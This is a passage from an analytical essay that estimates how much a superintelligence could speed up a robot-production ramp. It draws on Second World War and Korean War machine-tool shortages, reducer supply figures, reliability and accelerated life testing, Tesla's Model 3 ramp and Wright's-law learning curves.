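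The law also implies that rearranging a queue of similar-sized orders lets a planner change who waits but not the average wait. The average falls only if the backlog shrinks or output rises.

In 2025, buyers of large power transformers commonly waited two to four years, and makers of the biggest gas turbines were booking deliveries for around the end of the decade. Ordinary machine tools usually take months to arrive. A converted car plant has an advantage over an empty site because it already has a grid connection, so it may avoid the longest of these waits.

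### The wartime machine-tool shortage

When the United States began to rearm, officials knew they needed new plants, but many hadn't grasped that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools, according to American Machinist, a trade magazine. Toolmaking was a small industry, with sales of about $200 million in 1939. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* puts its output at $450 million in 1940 and $775 million in 1941, and the Senate committee gives $1,540 million for 1942. Output therefore roughly doubled each year. Aircraft production grew even faster in 1941 and 1942, which was possible partly because machine tools last for years, so each month's deliveries added to the machines already in the plants.

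Toolmakers achieved this mostly by adding people and hours. Their payrolls grew from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. Time also reported that they kept equipping car makers for new models until the government told them to stop in early 1941. In May 1941, William Knudsen, head of the Office of Production Management, was still appealing for an immediate move to three shifts and a seven-day week, according to the newspaper story *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941). A superintelligence would presumably have ended the car work and extended the hours a year earlier.

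Even so, demand stayed ahead of supply. The War Production Board, which directed American industry from January 1942, asked for $166 million of tools a month that year and got an average of $128 million. In December it announced that over a billion dollars' worth of orders remained unfilled and would take nine months to clear at the current rate, as the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942) reported. These figures fit Little's law, since nine months at $128 million is about $1.15 billion. (The Board also claimed that output was fifteen times the 1939 level, about double the growth in the dollar figures.)

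The same shortage returned in the Korean War, after years in which toolmakers had little work. A Texas firm ordered a lathe in September 1950 for delivery the following May. The maker postponed delivery five times, most recently to June 1952.

In the later figures, the expected wait for tools fell even though the value of orders in the backlog grew. In July 1951 the industry shipped $48 million of tools a month and had a backlog of 23 months, or about $1.1 billion. By early 1952 it was shipping $86 million a month, and its backlog was 17 months, or nearly $1.5 billion. Swan Bergstrom, the official in charge, expected output to rise by another $5 million a month until the summer. If that rise had continued, the industry would have cleared the backlog in about twelve and a half months, which agrees with his statement to the committee that most builders would have free dates within about a year.

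### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

Toolmakers and the customers waiting for their tools both needed metal. At first the government handled shortages by grading orders and requiring suppliers to fill the highest grade first. Officials had a strong incentive to give their own orders the top grade, A-1, so it soon meant very little. The government then split A-1 into ten grades and later added higher ones.

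*Full Tide of War*, part of an administrative history of the wartime government, calls this a queue system and describes how rationing replaced it. The War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942 to ration carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium. Fourteen agencies, including the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, received quarterly allotments (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their subcontractors. An allotment number accompanied each order down to the mill and worked as a ration ticket.

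The plan forced agencies to fit their programmes to the supply. For the last quarter of 1943, they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the Board expected mills to make 15.4 million. The Board allotted them about 85 percent of what they requested.

Many historians credit the plan with the success of American war production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, argue that it came too late. The plan became compulsory in July 1943, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October. Both then fell because orders fell, so the metals were no longer very scarce. Statistical tests on the monthly figures show that growth sped up after Pearl Harbor and slowed around the end of 1943, but they show no general acceleration when the plan took effect. In the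 Maritime Commission's shipyards, which used a lot of steel, output per hour of labour rose by about 12 percent between the plan's start and the production peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this gain as the most the plan could have added, and they think longer production runs explain most of it.

Their alternative explanation is that factories take time to build, and that much of the coordination came from firms pursuing high profits. They compare 1942 to a gold rush. For example, the aluminium company Alcoa had been slow to expand but tripled production between 1941 and 1943, after the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk.

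If they are right, the most celebrated piece of American wartime planning did little to shorten the ramp, but it also came after the shortage had eased, so it is a poor test of what planning could do during a shortage. The Board needed eight months to put its plan into full effect, apparently because it struggled to find experienced staff, which a superintelligence could supply at once.

### Bad planning or too little capacity?

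Planning was often bad. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines stopped briefly because they ran out of materials. Inspectors found some shipyards holding steel they couldn't use for another 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. Surplus Record (1942), a machinery trade publication, complained that some firms were holding back critical tools that other contractors were desperate to find. During the Korean War, small manufacturers needed machine tools to win defence contracts and defence contracts to get machine tools. One found a lathe still in its crate in a shed behind a Florida high school, which had acquired it from surplus stocks.

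Parts were harder to manage than metals. A shipbuilder might have all the steel it needed but too few valves or motors. When orders were rated equally urgent, suppliers filled them by date, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for equipment it needed immediately. In 1943 the Board tried to link each order for scarce parts to the ship or tank that would use them. The paperwork made the system unworkable, so in February 1944 the Board dropped the special category for these orders and simplified the procedure. A superintelligence should be extremely good at matching parts to the products that need them, provided that suppliers report their stocks honestly. Wartime reporting was not always honest, and aircraft officials exaggerated their aluminium needs to get a bigger share.

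The shortage of capacity was at least as serious. In January 1942 the military programmes for the year totalled about $60 billion, while the Board's theoretical maximum for output was about $40 billion. Industry beat that maximum by 10 percent and still fell far short of the programmes. *Full Tide of War* concludes that no amount of juggling could have met the demand.

These figures give a rough idea of how much time better planning might have saved. Suppose one machine-tool order in three, the share by which the military's plans exceeded the maximum, was for a programme that other shortages would have held up anyway. Cancelling those orders would have cut the queue from nine months to six, a speed-up factor of 1.5.

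The Korean War provides another estimate. For the first year, price controls discouraged toolmakers from expanding, and the government gave them little help. Their monthly shipments still rose from about $25 million to $48 million, a doubling time of nearly 13 months. In July 1951 the government ordered its agencies to clear the bottleneck. It raised the price ceilings, gave toolmakers priority for metal and the machines they needed, and placed more than a billion dollars of advance orders so they could expand without waiting for private customers. Toolmakers passed work to 1,200 subcontractors. Over the next six months the doubling time fell to about seven months, so growth was 1.8 times faster.

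Some of that gain may have come from expansions that firms had begun earlier. A superintelligence would surely have acted sooner and better than the officials of 1951, and it could also have cancelled unnecessary orders. A twofold or threefold gain over a badly managed shortage therefore seems possible. But much of what worked in 1951 was money and government authority, which a wartime base case already includes.

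### The parts that limit robot production

A modern robot programme would face different shortages. Epoch AI compared the world's output of each major component with the number a humanoid needs. Most are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 percent of the cameras. Battery supply is also far from limiting production at that scale.

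Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, are in the tightest supply. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year, and Epoch's humanoid needs six, mainly for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. They make about two million cycloidal reducers a year, and each humanoid needs four. The supply of either type is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no reducers go to other customers.

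If the 12 million robots a year in *AI 2027* were all humanoids of this kind, output of many components would have to grow at the same time.

| Component | Humanoids a year from current output | Growth needed for 12 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 10-fold |
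| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8-fold |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 5-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.6-fold |

Epoch warns that its production figures are probably too low for several of these parts, because manufacturers publish little data. All of these shortages look possible to overcome, but a robot needs every part, so robot production is limited by the part whose supply grows most slowly.

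Epoch thinks a demand shock could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold in about three years with humans in charge, enough for five to 15 million humanoids a year. Output would have to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 every year, which is faster than American toolmakers managed in the Second World War.

It may still be realistic. Reducers require accuracy to within micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms of a chip plant, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding on thin profits. Because the industry is also small, reducer makers given priority for grinding machines might get most of what they wanted without overwhelming the toolmakers, which was impossible when a whole economy was rearming. But the programme's other suppliers would want machines too.

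### Redesign, substitution and buying plants

A designer can also reduce the number of scarce parts in each robot. Epoch's baseline robot already has fairly simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most companies copied that design, demand for reducers could more than triple. But better software can make up for simpler hardware. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers, and warehouse work seldom needs fingers.

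Using fewer of one scarce part may not help much if another part also limits production. A robot on wheels might need two planetary reducers instead of six, which would raise the limit set by planetary reducers to 1.5 million robots a year, but its four cycloidal reducers would still limit production to 500,000. If a superintelligence found a design that could use any of the three types of reducer in any joint, current output would be enough for about 770,000 robots a year, because the world makes about 17 million reducers a year and Epoch's figures imply 22 per humanoid. If the design also needed only ten reducers, the limit would rise to 1.7 million.

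Reaching 12 million would then still require reducer output to grow sevenfold, instead of 24-fold. If output doubled every year, this would save nearly two years. Redesign is probably the most valuable contribution intelligence could make to procurement, because much of the work happens on a computer and the saving applies to every robot. But a robot with fewer joints may be worse at building factories.

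Substituting materials worked well in the war when the substitute was already abundant. *Steel* magazine reported in December 1942 that Army designers were using more steel to save scarcer aluminium and copper, with no loss of performance and sometimes an improvement (Penton Publishing, 1942). Officials also cut the range of builders' hardware from 27,000 items to 3,500, which lets factories make longer runs of each. A superintelligence could find many such changes. Synthetic rubber took much longer because it needed a new industry.

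A rich company could buy the reducer makers, run their plants day and night, and turn away other customers, but the plants would still have the same machines. Those customers include makers of industrial robot arms, which use precision reducers in their joints, so cutting them off would leave fewer arms to equip the new factories.

Greater intelligence could help find idle machines, but the Korean War shows that the search may yield little. By May 1952, federal officials had located 2,681 surplus machine tools in schools and colleges and assigned 397 of them to defence users. American toolmakers built 30,000 machine tools in October 1942, so 397 was about ten hours of output at that rate.

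The car industry's gear plants would be more useful than the parts that cars and robots share. Those parts are batteries, cameras, chips and motors, which are mostly plentiful already. Manufacturers make tens of millions of automatic gearboxes a year, and most conventional ones contain planetary gears. Robot joints need smaller gears with less play between the teeth, so the plants would need new tooling and probably some new machines. Ford found with aircraft engines that similar products can need very different equipment. Still, the plants already have trained gear-cutters and working machines. A superintelligence could quickly work out which machines came closest to the required accuracy, and the company could then order only the missing ones.

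## Can testing and commissioning be made faster?

After the machines arrive, engineers still have to get them working together and test whether the product is good enough. This may have been the longer part of the ramp at Willow Run, where more than half of the ramp time came after the first bomber.

Testing has to show that the design works, that the product lasts, and that the line makes it consistently. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes quality, which is how many units meet their specification when they leave the factory, from reliability, which is how many still do after months of use. A superintelligence could test more robots at once or replace some tests with simulation, but neither helps equally with checking design, durability and consistency.

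| Job | More robots on test | Better simulation | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that the design works | Helps find rare faults | Helps a lot with movement, strength and heat | Building and changing prototypes |
| Showing that it lasts | Helps with random failures but not with wear | Helps where engineers understand how a part fails | Wear, corrosion and metal fatigue |
| Showing that the line makes it consistently | Helps once the line is running | Helps with robot programs, timing and collisions | Running the real line at full speed |

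### Ten days with 100 robots

Suppose a buyer wants robots that run for 10,000 hours between failures on average. Assume a constant failure rate, meaning that an old robot is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If M is the mean time between failures, the chance of seeing no failures in a total of T robot-hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−T/M)

For 90 percent confidence, the test must be long enough that robots that fail once every 10,000 hours on average would have only a one-in-ten chance of completing it without a failure. The required test time is T = 10,000 × ln 10, or about 23,000 robot-hours. One robot would need more than two and a half years, but 100 robots would need less than ten days and 1,000 would need less than one day. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a guide from an engineering-software company, confirms that this formula is enough when nothing fails. A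 single failure would raise the total to about 39,000 robot-hours, or 16 days with 100 robots.

All of this assumes a constant failure rate. According to NIST, most products have a high failure rate at first, which falls over several weeks or a few months. The rate then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and finally climbs as materials wear out. Engineers call this the bathtub curve, after its shape. In a ten-day test each robot runs for only 230 hours, so the test would miss failures from wear, such as a gear that always fails at 5,000 hours.

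NIST gives an example of car fuel pumps that become more likely to fail as they age. The share that has failed after t hours is 1 − e^(−(t/8,000)^1.5), so 30 percent fail within 4,000 hours, and the mean life is about 7,200 hours, well short of the required 10,000. If engineers ran 100 of these pumps for 230 hours each, they would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no failures and wrongly passing them. The test is supposed to pass products this bad less than 10 percent of the time. Running 1,000 pumps for 23 hours each would make a wrong pass even more likely, because every pump would be younger when the test ended.

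### Making parts fail sooner

Engineers get round some of this by testing under harsher conditions than the product will meet in use, which is known as accelerated life testing. If heat makes a part fail in the same way but 100 times sooner, a week in an oven can replace nearly two years of use. The usual formula for heat is the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration factor = e^((ΔH/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

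T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins. k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. ΔH is the activation energy, roughly the energy needed to start the reaction that ruins the part. It depends on the material and the type of failure.

The result is extremely sensitive to ΔH. NIST calculates that going from 25°C to 125°C speeds up failure 133-fold if ΔH is 0.5 electronvolts, and 17,597-fold if it is 1.0. One day in the oven is therefore equivalent to about four months of use in the first case and about 48 years in the second. A superintelligence that understood materials better than people do might estimate ΔH well from theory, but relying on that estimate without testing at several temperatures would be rash.

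The Arrhenius equation works for chemical reactions and for the slow movement of atoms through a material, which cause many electronic failures. It doesn't cover metal fatigue or most other mechanical damage, so it is useful for a robot's circuit boards but much less useful for its gears, bearings and cables. Engineers can test those by running them day and night, or under heavier loads. In the standard formula for ball bearings, life falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load wears them out eight times faster. If robots need to last only a year, as Kokotajlo has suggested, engineers could test their bearings this way in under seven weeks.

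NIST warns that different types of failure are unlikely to share one acceleration factor, so a single factor probably won't work for a whole robot. Too much stress can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use, such as a gear tooth snapping before it has had time to wear. A good planner would test the gears, cables and batteries in separate tests run at the same time, and the part whose testing is hardest to accelerate would determine the finishing date.

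### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how long testing can take even when design takes only days. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's sequence two days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* dates the first batch for human trials to 7 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. On 27 July, NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020) announced the large trial to test whether the vaccine prevented disease. Moderna reported the main results on 30 November, and US regulators authorised emergency use on 18 December.

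That is 340 days from the finished design to authorisation, and 277 of them came after the first human dose. Even an instant design would have saved only two days. (Those two days also rested on years of earlier research into related viruses and this type of vaccine.)

*SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies* explains that the large trial had to reach 151 cases of Covid-19 and an average follow-up of two months. More volunteers would have produced the cases sooner but couldn't have shortened the follow-up. Similarly, testing more robots at once can reveal random failures sooner, but not wear. The trial recorded 196 cases, only 11 of them among vaccinated people. With an effect this large, far fewer cases would have been convincing. If the vaccine had done nothing, the chance of 19 or more of the first 20 cases falling in the unvaccinated half would have been about one in 50,000. Cleverer statistics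 could therefore have shortened the wait for cases, but the trial would still have needed the follow-up to catch side effects that take weeks to appear.

Robots should be much easier to test than vaccines. A vaccine goes into healthy people, so regulators want strong evidence before anyone sells it. A robot company can break hundreds of robots on purpose and put the early ones behind fences in its own plants, where a failure mostly costs money. *AI 2027* also assumes that governments waive the usual rules. Robots that work among the public would probably need more evidence.

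In the vaccine programme, the American government also saved time by paying for doses before the trials had finished, so that production could overlap with testing. A robot company could likewise start production while its durability tests were still running, and accept that it might have to scrap or repair what it had made.

### Tesla's Model 3

Showing that a line works consistently takes a lot of output. To show with 90 percent confidence that fewer than one robot in 1,000 is faulty, a line has to make about 2,300 in a row without a fault. A plant the size of Ford's in Louisville, making 270,000 robots a year, could do that in about three days. A line that barely works might make ten robots a day, and would need more than seven months. Engineers can learn faster by measuring each part than by counting faulty robots, but they still need the line to run.

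Tesla's Model 3 production line took a long time to run properly, and the delay is well documented. Car makers usually try out a new line with cheap temporary tools before ordering the permanent ones. Toh (2017), in *Tesla's Big Model 3 Bet Is Riding on This Risky Strategy*, reported that Musk was skipping this step and relying on computer simulation instead. Tesla had used temporary tools for its earlier Model X, but in its hurry it ordered the permanent ones before it could apply what it had learned. The Model X reached customers nearly two years late, according to Inverse, and some early buyers reported faulty doors and touchscreens. Given that experience, skipping the step for the Model 3 was not obviously foolish.

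Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2017 2Q* (2017) set the first targets in the table below. The results come from Tesla's later letters and Fortune (2018).

| Date of forecast | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Just over 1,500 cars from July to September | 260 |
| August 2017 | 5,000 a week by the end of December | 2,425 in the whole quarter |
| November 2017 | 5,000 a week by late March 2018 | 2,020 in a week at the end of March |
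| Early 2018 | 2,500 a week by the end of March | 2,020 in a week at the end of March |
| May 2018 | About 5,000 a week in about two months | Reached in the last week of June |

Even June 2018 is an early date for the end of the ramp. Tesla again made 5,000 cars a week several times in July, but it forecast 50,000 to 55,000 for July through September, or about 4,000 a week.

The worst early problem was at the Nevada plant, on the line that packed battery cells into modules. Tesla had to take over key parts of the first two of the line's four zones from suppliers and redesign much of them (Tesla, 2017). Musk blamed a supplier for telling Tesla that the equipment was in good shape. Industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid had heard from several sources that Tesla was having suppliers ship equipment untested and trying to debug it on the factory floor, where faults take more time and money to fix. Tesla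 did not comment on this for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production* (2017). If Abuelsamid's sources were right, Tesla probably lost far more time on the redesign than it had saved on testing.

Part of the fix was to use fewer robots. In May 2018, Tesla (2018) admitted that it had added "too much automation too quickly". It introduced partly manual processes on the battery line, in the system that moved parts, and at two steps of final assembly. It also planned to stop production for about ten days that quarter to fix bottlenecks.

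By then final assembly was becoming the next obstacle. The main assembly line used hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, and the lifters were out of service too often. Tesla built another line with a simpler layout, similar to the one it already used for its older models, which helped it reach 5,000 cars a week (Tesla 2018).

A better planner could have avoided a lot of this, since the simpler layout already existed. But Tesla had planned to go from the first cars to 5,000 a week in about six months, and it took twelve. A superintelligence that avoided every setback and kept to the plan would have been twice as fast. To be five times as fast, it would have had to finish in under two and a half months, less than half the time in a plan that itself proved far too optimistic.

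### Testing a line in software

A superintelligence might beat Tesla's original schedule by finding faults before the equipment arrived. In virtual commissioning, engineers build a software model of the line and test its control programs on the model. They can find robots that collide or machines stuck waiting for each other while the real equipment is still on order, so finding these faults doesn't delay production.

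Audi simulated the tools, the assembly line and the entire factory on computers for a plant in Mexico, and said that production started 30 percent faster than usual. If that means 30 percent less time, the speed-up factor is about 1.4. This is the company's own claim about one plant, and simulation has improved since. Peter Hochholdinger, an Audi executive involved in that launch, was Tesla's vice president of production by the time Toh was writing. Tesla also had simulation, but its line still had serious faults.

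The lifters illustrate a likely reason. Suppose a line has 300 lifters that break down independently, and it runs only when all of them work. If each works 99 percent of the time, the line runs only about 5 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it runs about 74 percent of the time. A planner can calculate this before ordering the lifters, but the answer depends on a breakdown rate that somebody has to measure. A superintelligence would surely run a few lifters hard in a workshop before buying hundreds.

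Simulation has done better at teaching robots to move. Developers now routinely train walking robots in simulation, where thousands of copies can practise at once, and then run the learned software on real machines. Walking suits simulation because it mostly involves stiff bodies and firm ground, which are easier to model than soft and floppy materials. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018), Musk said Tesla had automated "some pretty silly things", and one of his examples was a robot that placed fibreglass mats on battery packs.

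Alexander accepted in his conversation with Patel that no simulation would be perfect, but he expected a superintelligence to have much better ones than today's. That seems right. If avoiding Tesla's mistakes doubled its speed and simulation gave another factor of 1.4, commissioning would be 2.8 times faster. The two gains overlap, since good simulation is one way to avoid mistakes, but better simulation than Audi's could make up for that. A factor of two to three seems reasonable for commissioning. A factor of five would require most of the remaining faults to be predictable as well.

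### How much can one test teach?

Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to learn more from each test than people do, but he doesn't claim that it could skip testing. In *AI 2027* the AIs still depend on real-world experience, which they gain by having many factories and laboratories build and test their designs.

Human statisticians can already replace some testing with evidence from earlier work. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the American Defense Department's testing office, gives an example in which a vehicle may fail once and still pass. The standard method requires 7,780 miles of driving, while a method that includes earlier evidence requires 2,940, or 2.6 times less. However, a new type of robot would have less earlier evidence to draw on than a new version of an old truck.

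Better measurement could save more time. Very reliable products are hard to test because, as NIST points out, the precision of a reliability estimate depends on how many units fail. A test in which five out of ten fail is more informative than one in which two out of 1,000 do. But if engineers can measure how much metal a gear has lost after 200 hours, they can work out when it will fail instead of waiting for it to break. A superintelligence could do this for every moving part in every robot on test, which might turn a year of waiting into a few weeks.

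This method fails when the damage hasn't started, or when nobody is looking at the right part. In 2018 Tesla recalled 125,000 Model S cars because of corrosion in steering bolts, years after the model went on sale. A salt-spray test might have revealed the problem within weeks if somebody had suspected those bolts. People can't check every one of a car's thousands of parts closely, but a superintelligence that assigned a copy of itself to each part could come much closer. It would have more trouble with faults that need an unusual combination of causes, such as a certain grease, a cold warehouse and a batch of slightly soft steel. The best way to find those is to run many robots in many different places.

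Finding a fault late matters less if it is easy to fix. Tesla used customers' feedback to shorten the Model 3's braking distance with a software update to cars already on the road. A superintelligence could presumably write such updates within hours, but worn gears and corroded bolts would still need new parts and someone to fit them.

A fast ramp also makes faults that take months to appear more dangerous, because a smaller share of the robots is old enough to show them. If the total number of robots ever made doubles every year, about 70 percent of them are more than six months old, compared with a quarter if it doubles every three months. If a bad part fails after six months, a company making a million robots a month could build six million with that part before the first failure.

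## Would superintelligence change the learning curve?

Production usually gets cheaper with practice. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of planes against their place in the production sequence and found a regular decline. Economists now call the pattern Wright's law:

unit cost = a × X^(−b)

X is cumulative output, the number of units made so far. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Every doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20 percent fall per doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b = 0.32. Solar panels have followed roughly this curve, according to What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?*

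Suppose a company has made 20,000 robots and the latest took 200 hours of labour. On this curve, the 40,000th takes 160 hours and the 80,000th takes 128. After ten doublings, at about 20 million robots, a robot takes 21 hours. Each doubling requires the company to make as many new robots as it has already made.

Nobody has good data on the curve for robots. Forethought found one estimate, from the investment firm ARK Invest, in which a single doubling halves the cost, but ARK doesn't provide the raw data. In hardware industries generally, halving the cost takes 1 to 2.5 doublings, which means a fall of 24 to 50 percent per doubling. So 20 percent may be too low for robots, although the wartime evidence suggests it could also be too high.

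### How much of the gain is learning?

A learning curve can fall even if no one learned from production. A firm that makes more of something usually also buys better machines and spends more on research. A lower price can also raise cumulative output by attracting customers. Some learning does happen without new investment, as at the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose about 2 percent a year for 15 years. But a superintelligence that learns faster can speed up only the part of the gain that comes from learning.

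The classic example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tested whether the yards' productivity rose with cumulative output or with time. The effect of time disappeared once he included output, so he attributed the productivity gains to experience. The yards had a lot to learn because they had introduced mass production and hired people who were new to shipbuilding.

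Later work credited learning with much less of the productivity gain. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records on the yards' investment and ship quality. He found that including investment changed the estimated rate of learning, and that the yards had achieved part of their productivity gain at the expense of quality. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, read his results as showing that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more equipment. Faster learning wouldn't have supplied that equipment.

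Lafond and colleagues also ran a much broader test. They collected 152 monthly series on labour per unit for aircraft, ships and Ford vehicles, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and price indices for military contracts. War production suits this question because demand depended on the fighting more than on price. Output also rose and then fell, which makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. (Officials probably did favour productive plants when they placed orders, so the war isn't a perfect experiment.)

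The table converts their estimates into the fall per doubling of cumulative output.

| Data | Fall per doubling, experience alone | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The estimate for contract prices becomes imprecise when time is included. Another statistical method gives Wright's 20 percent for the labour data if it treats experience as the only explanation. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

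For robot forecasts, a 20 percent fall per doubling is reasonable for labour but may be too fast for total cost. In the lower rows, the total cost of most military products fell much more slowly. Part of that gap may reflect different products, because aircraft dominate the labour data and improved unusually fast. But the gap also appears within a single aircraft, Boeing's B-17 bomber. Its labour per airframe fell by 89 percent, while the price the government paid, most of which was for materials, fell by only 40 percent.

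A robot also contains many parts, such as cameras, that manufacturers already make in huge numbers. Even a million robots would add almost nothing to the industry's experience of making these parts. Cost reductions from robot production should therefore come mainly from assembly and from parts specific to robots, such as the precision gears in the joints.

Superintelligence might speed up the part of the decline due to time more than the part due to experience. If the time-related part comes from engineers thinking, or from ideas that spread from other industries, a faster thinker could bring it forward. If superintelligence made that part five times faster and left the experience-related part unchanged, labour per unit would fall 2.3 times as fast as before, and the unit cost of products 3.4 times as fast. But Lafond and colleagues can't tell what causes the time trend. If new machines explain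 most of it, faster thinking would help much less.

### What Boeing learned

Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* uses records from Boeing's Seattle plant to investigate what caused the learning curve for the B-17, a four-engined bomber. The first five planes of the main production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 a plane took 15,316 hours. On the fitted curve, the hours per plane fall by 27.9 percent with each doubling of cumulative output.

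Bigger facilities don't explain most of this. Boeing had spent 69 percent of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1941 and 96 percent a year later. The plane didn't become simpler to build either, since the Army kept adding guns and other equipment. More skilled workers can't explain it, because the plant reached its best performance with a largely inexperienced workforce. Experienced men left for the armed forces or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with whoever it could find. The number of women at the plant rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944, and few of them had worked in a factory before the war.

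According to Mishina, the improvement was in how the work was organised. Assembly took about 80 percent of the labour, and a large part of that went on correcting parts that didn't fit. Boeing reduced these errors with templates, illustrated instructions and better procedures for making tools. It also divided the plane into more sub-assemblies, so more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. As the flow of work became tighter, coordination took more effort. The department that dealt with suppliers grew from six people to 130, and production planning and control grew from 200 to 2,960, although the later figure includes staff for a newer bomber.

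This supports high expectations for superintelligence. Tracking suppliers, scheduling parts and writing clear instructions are cognitive tasks, and Boeing needed thousands of people to do them. If the learning had been in the workers' manual skills, a planner would have had to wait for each new worker to practise.

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) report similar evidence from a modern car assembly plant. They followed defects and labour, and traced how learning on one shift reached the workers on another. They concluded that the workers helped to discover improvements, but that most of the resulting knowledge became part of how the plant operated rather than staying with the workers. A superintelligence could pass on such improvements to every shift and plant within minutes, at least where they consist of instructions rather than new equipment.

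Organisations may also forget what they learn. An earlier study of the Liberty yards estimated that only about 3 percent of their knowledge survived for a year, which seems implausibly low. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data and found much less forgetting, possibly none. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard) found forgetting at a maker of commercial aircraft. An AI with complete records could prevent some forgetting, but that would save little in a year-long ramp that never slows down.

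Mishina's result is less favourable to fast learners. He tested three measures of experience: time since production began, cumulative output, and the plant's highest monthly output to date. Highest monthly output explained labour hours best. When production fell in late 1944, cumulative output kept growing, but labour per plane rose again to 21,357 hours. Mishina therefore thinks that Boeing learned by stretching, meaning that each attempt at a higher rate exposed problems that managers then had to solve.

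The plant was also preparing to make a different bomber in 1944, which could have disrupted the work. Lafond and colleagues found that Mishina's result doesn't hold generally in their data. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, kept getting cheaper to make after monthly output fell from its peak of 400. But if Mishina is right about even some products, a superintelligence can't learn everything it needs from a small pilot line, however carefully it studies each unit, and has to keep raising the production rate to find out what goes wrong.

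### A one-time gain or a steeper curve?

In an online discussion of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote it, guessed that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each robot produced. He thought this would give a one-time gain, after which costs would fall at the old Wright's law rate for each doubling of cumulative production.

Learning ten times as much from each robot has the same effect as having made ten times as many robots, which is equivalent to 3.3 extra doublings of production, since 2^3.3 is about 10. If cost falls 20 percent per doubling, it drops to 10^(−0.32), or about 48 percent, of the human-run cost and stays at that ratio from then on. With the smaller falls in Lafond and colleagues' data, cost drops to 61 percent at 14 percent per doubling, and only to 88 percent at 4 percent per doubling.

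The full gain arrives at once only if the superintelligence can also learn ten times as much as people did from the robots they have already made. If it learns faster only from new robots, then by the time the company has doubled the total number it has made, it has the equivalent of 11 times its original experience, where people would have twice as much. Each robot then costs 58 percent of what it would with people in charge, and this figure approaches 48 percent as the company makes more robots.

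A commenter on the analysis argued that intelligence should also make the curve steeper, because engineers who learn faster and need fewer experiments should cut costs more with each doubling. The table compares a one-time tenfold gain with a curve on which cost falls by 35 percent per doubling. Cost starts at 100.

| Doublings | Human-run, 20% per doubling | One-time gain, then 20% | Steeper curve, 35% per doubling |
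|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 38 | 65 |
| 3 | 51 | 24 | 27 |
| 5 | 33 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 1.3 |

The one-time gain makes robots cheaper than the steeper curve does for the first three and a half doublings. A company that has already built 20,000 robots would reach that point at about 240,000, which is roughly a week's output at a million a month. After ten doublings, robots on the steeper curve cost just over a quarter as much as they would with the one-time gain, and an eighth as much as on the human-run curve.

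Davidson objected that a permanently steeper curve has strange consequences. A superintelligence might learn ten times as much per robot as people do at the start, but he questioned why that ratio should keep rising. In the table, people would need more than 19 doublings to match the cost that the steeper curve reaches in ten. They would have to make about 630 times as many robots to learn the same amount, and that ratio would grow with every further doubling.

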